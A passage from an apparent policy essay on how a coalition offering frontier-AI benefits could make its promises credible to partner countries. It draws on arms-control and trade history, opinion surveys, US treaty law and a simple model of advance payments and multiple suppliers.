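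Iran could respond because most of its concessions were reversible, whereas Ukraine no longer had its warheads. A country asked to give up frontier AI would therefore be wise to keep its engineers and some of its chips. But the more it kept, the less sure the coalition could be that it had stopped developing frontier AI.

### How autocracies compare

Ryan recalls that the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for biological weapons in July 2001. This differs from breaking a treaty, because the United States had not signed the draft and remained bound by the 1972 convention that bans the weapons. American officials said that the inspections would fail to catch cheats and could expose secrets from biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Other governments had spent years negotiating in the belief that the United States wanted an agreement. The episode is therefore better evidence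 that a democracy can withdraw its support during negotiations than that it will break a treaty it has signed.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. An accident at one of its plants in 1979 released anthrax that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

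In a 1984 declaration, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms and way of life for 50 years after 1997. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020. Britain said the following year that China was in breach of the declaration, which China denies.

Autocracies have also kept some demanding agreements. Under a 1987 treaty with the United States, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles by 1991, more than twice as many as the United States did, while American inspectors watched. The inspections help explain why the Soviet Union kept this promise but broke the one on germ weapons, which had no inspections.

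In these cases the United States withdrew from its agreements openly, while the worst Soviet breach was secret. If that pattern held for AI, China would know at once that Washington had abandoned a deal, but Washington might take years to discover a hidden Chinese project. An open American withdrawal would still hurt a small country that had no other source of advanced AI.

### Promises that lasted

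The 1958 agreement with Britain has survived every change of government on both sides, and in 2024 the two countries removed the need to renew parts of it every ten years. NATO has lasted even longer. Its members have invoked their mutual defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many then sent troops to Afghanistan, although the number of troops and how long they stayed varied greatly between members.

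The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is closer to an exchange of benefits for restraint. Developing countries agreed to stop using certain chemicals but got ten years longer than rich ones to do it. From 1991, a fund paid for by rich countries covered the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Seven developed and seven developing countries govern the fund, and neither group can outvote the other. It has received more than $4 billion, and developing countries ended nearly all their production of CFCs, the main chemicals, by 2010.

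The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, much as O'Keefe's club would restrict chips. But industry had good substitutes for CFCs, and no country expected CFCs to determine the balance of power. The rich countries' promise also cost little to keep. A coalition might find it much harder to keep sharing AI models once those models became important to its armies.

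### What people abroad believe

In 2025, Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. An American offer might therefore be more convincing if the EU signed it too.

The Democracy Perception Index, a survey for the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, measures countries' reputations more generally. The 2025 edition is based on an April poll of over 111,000 people in 100 countries. The United States' net score, the share of positive views minus the share of negative ones, fell to −5 per cent from +22 per cent a year earlier. China's rose from +5 to +14 per cent. The 2024 edition covered only 53 countries, so the wider sample might explain part of the change.

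People trusted America more than China to regulate AI in one survey, but liked China more in the other. Neither survey covered whether these governments keep their word, and Pew did not poll in China or the Gulf monarchies. Governments rather than the public would decide whether to join a coalition, but a government would find it hard to defend a long-term sacrifice if its people disliked the country making the offer.

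### Treaties and laws

An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so it usually has support from both parties. Julian Nyarko's "Giving the Treaty a Purpose" (2019) found that American treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, which a president can make without that vote. Part of the difference may arise because presidents use treaties for the agreements they most want to last.

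A treaty would not bind a determined president. George W. Bush left a treaty on missile defence in 2002, and Trump left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, both without a vote in Congress. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that bars presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI agreement in the same way, but nobody has tested the NATO law in court. Congress can also override a treaty with a later law, so members of both houses would need to know what had been promised to whom, which they did not know about Britain's secret agreements.

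The two-thirds rule may also prevent an agreement altogether. In 1996 the Clinton administration signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, but the Senate voted against it 51 to 48 in 1999.

### Benefits in advance

The coalition could provide part of the benefits before a country gives anything up. In the club example, the benefits are worth 10, the country loses 4 through restraint, and its best outside offer is worth 5. Suppose the coalition provides benefits worth A in advance and the country thinks it will receive the rest with probability p. Joining is worthwhile if A + (10 − A)p − 4 is at least 5.

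The country must also have a reason to keep its promise after it receives the advance. If the outside offer has lapsed by then, breaking the promise saves the country 4 but loses it the remaining benefits, worth (10 − A)p on average. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile only if (10 − A)p is at least 4.

| Paid in advance | p needed to join | p needed to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
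| 3 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.67 | No value is high enough |

With these figures, the best advance is half. It lowers the trust needed from 0.9 to 0.8, while a larger advance would give a country that doubts the promise a reason to take it and resume building. Internet cables would again be a safer advance than chips.

### Shared ownership

Partners could own some of the data centres that serve them. In *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, Fedasiuk supports building AI jointly and warns of a backlash if Washington treats its partners "as vassals rather than stakeholders". The uranium enrichment company Urenco is an encouraging precedent. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created it under a 1970 treaty, and it still operates plants in all three countries.

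Iran had a worse experience. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought an indirect stake of about 10 per cent in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent $1 billion for its plant. Iran's revolutionary government cancelled the arrangement after 1979 but later demanded its share of the uranium. France refused to deliver it, and the two countries settled only in 1991, when France agreed to repay the loan with interest. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason not to rely on foreign suppliers.

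The plant was in France, so Iran's shares gave it no physical control. A data centre on a partner's own territory would be harder to cut off, because the partner's police could guard the building and its engineers could run the machines. But the data centre would still need new chips every few years, and it could run a frontier model without outside help only if the coalition handed over the weights. A partner that defected could then keep them.

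### Several suppliers

A country could also protect itself by dealing with several suppliers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three suppliers has a 70 per cent chance of keeping its promise and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one keeps its promise is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent.

The Iran agreement shows why suppliers may not be independent. France, Germany and Britain wanted to preserve it after Trump withdrew, but large companies such as the French oil firm Total left Iran because they feared losing access to American banks and customers. The three governments set up a channel to trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it.

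If an American withdrawal had a 50 per cent chance of forcing the other two suppliers to follow, the chance of keeping at least one supplier would fall from 97 to about 84 per cent. The risk of such forced withdrawals is currently high for AI, because most developers outside China depend on American chips or on factories that must obey American export rules. Washington's control over the supply chain would let the coalition deny chips to its adversaries, but it also makes it difficult for the coalition's partners to protect themselves against a broken American promise, unless they buy from China.
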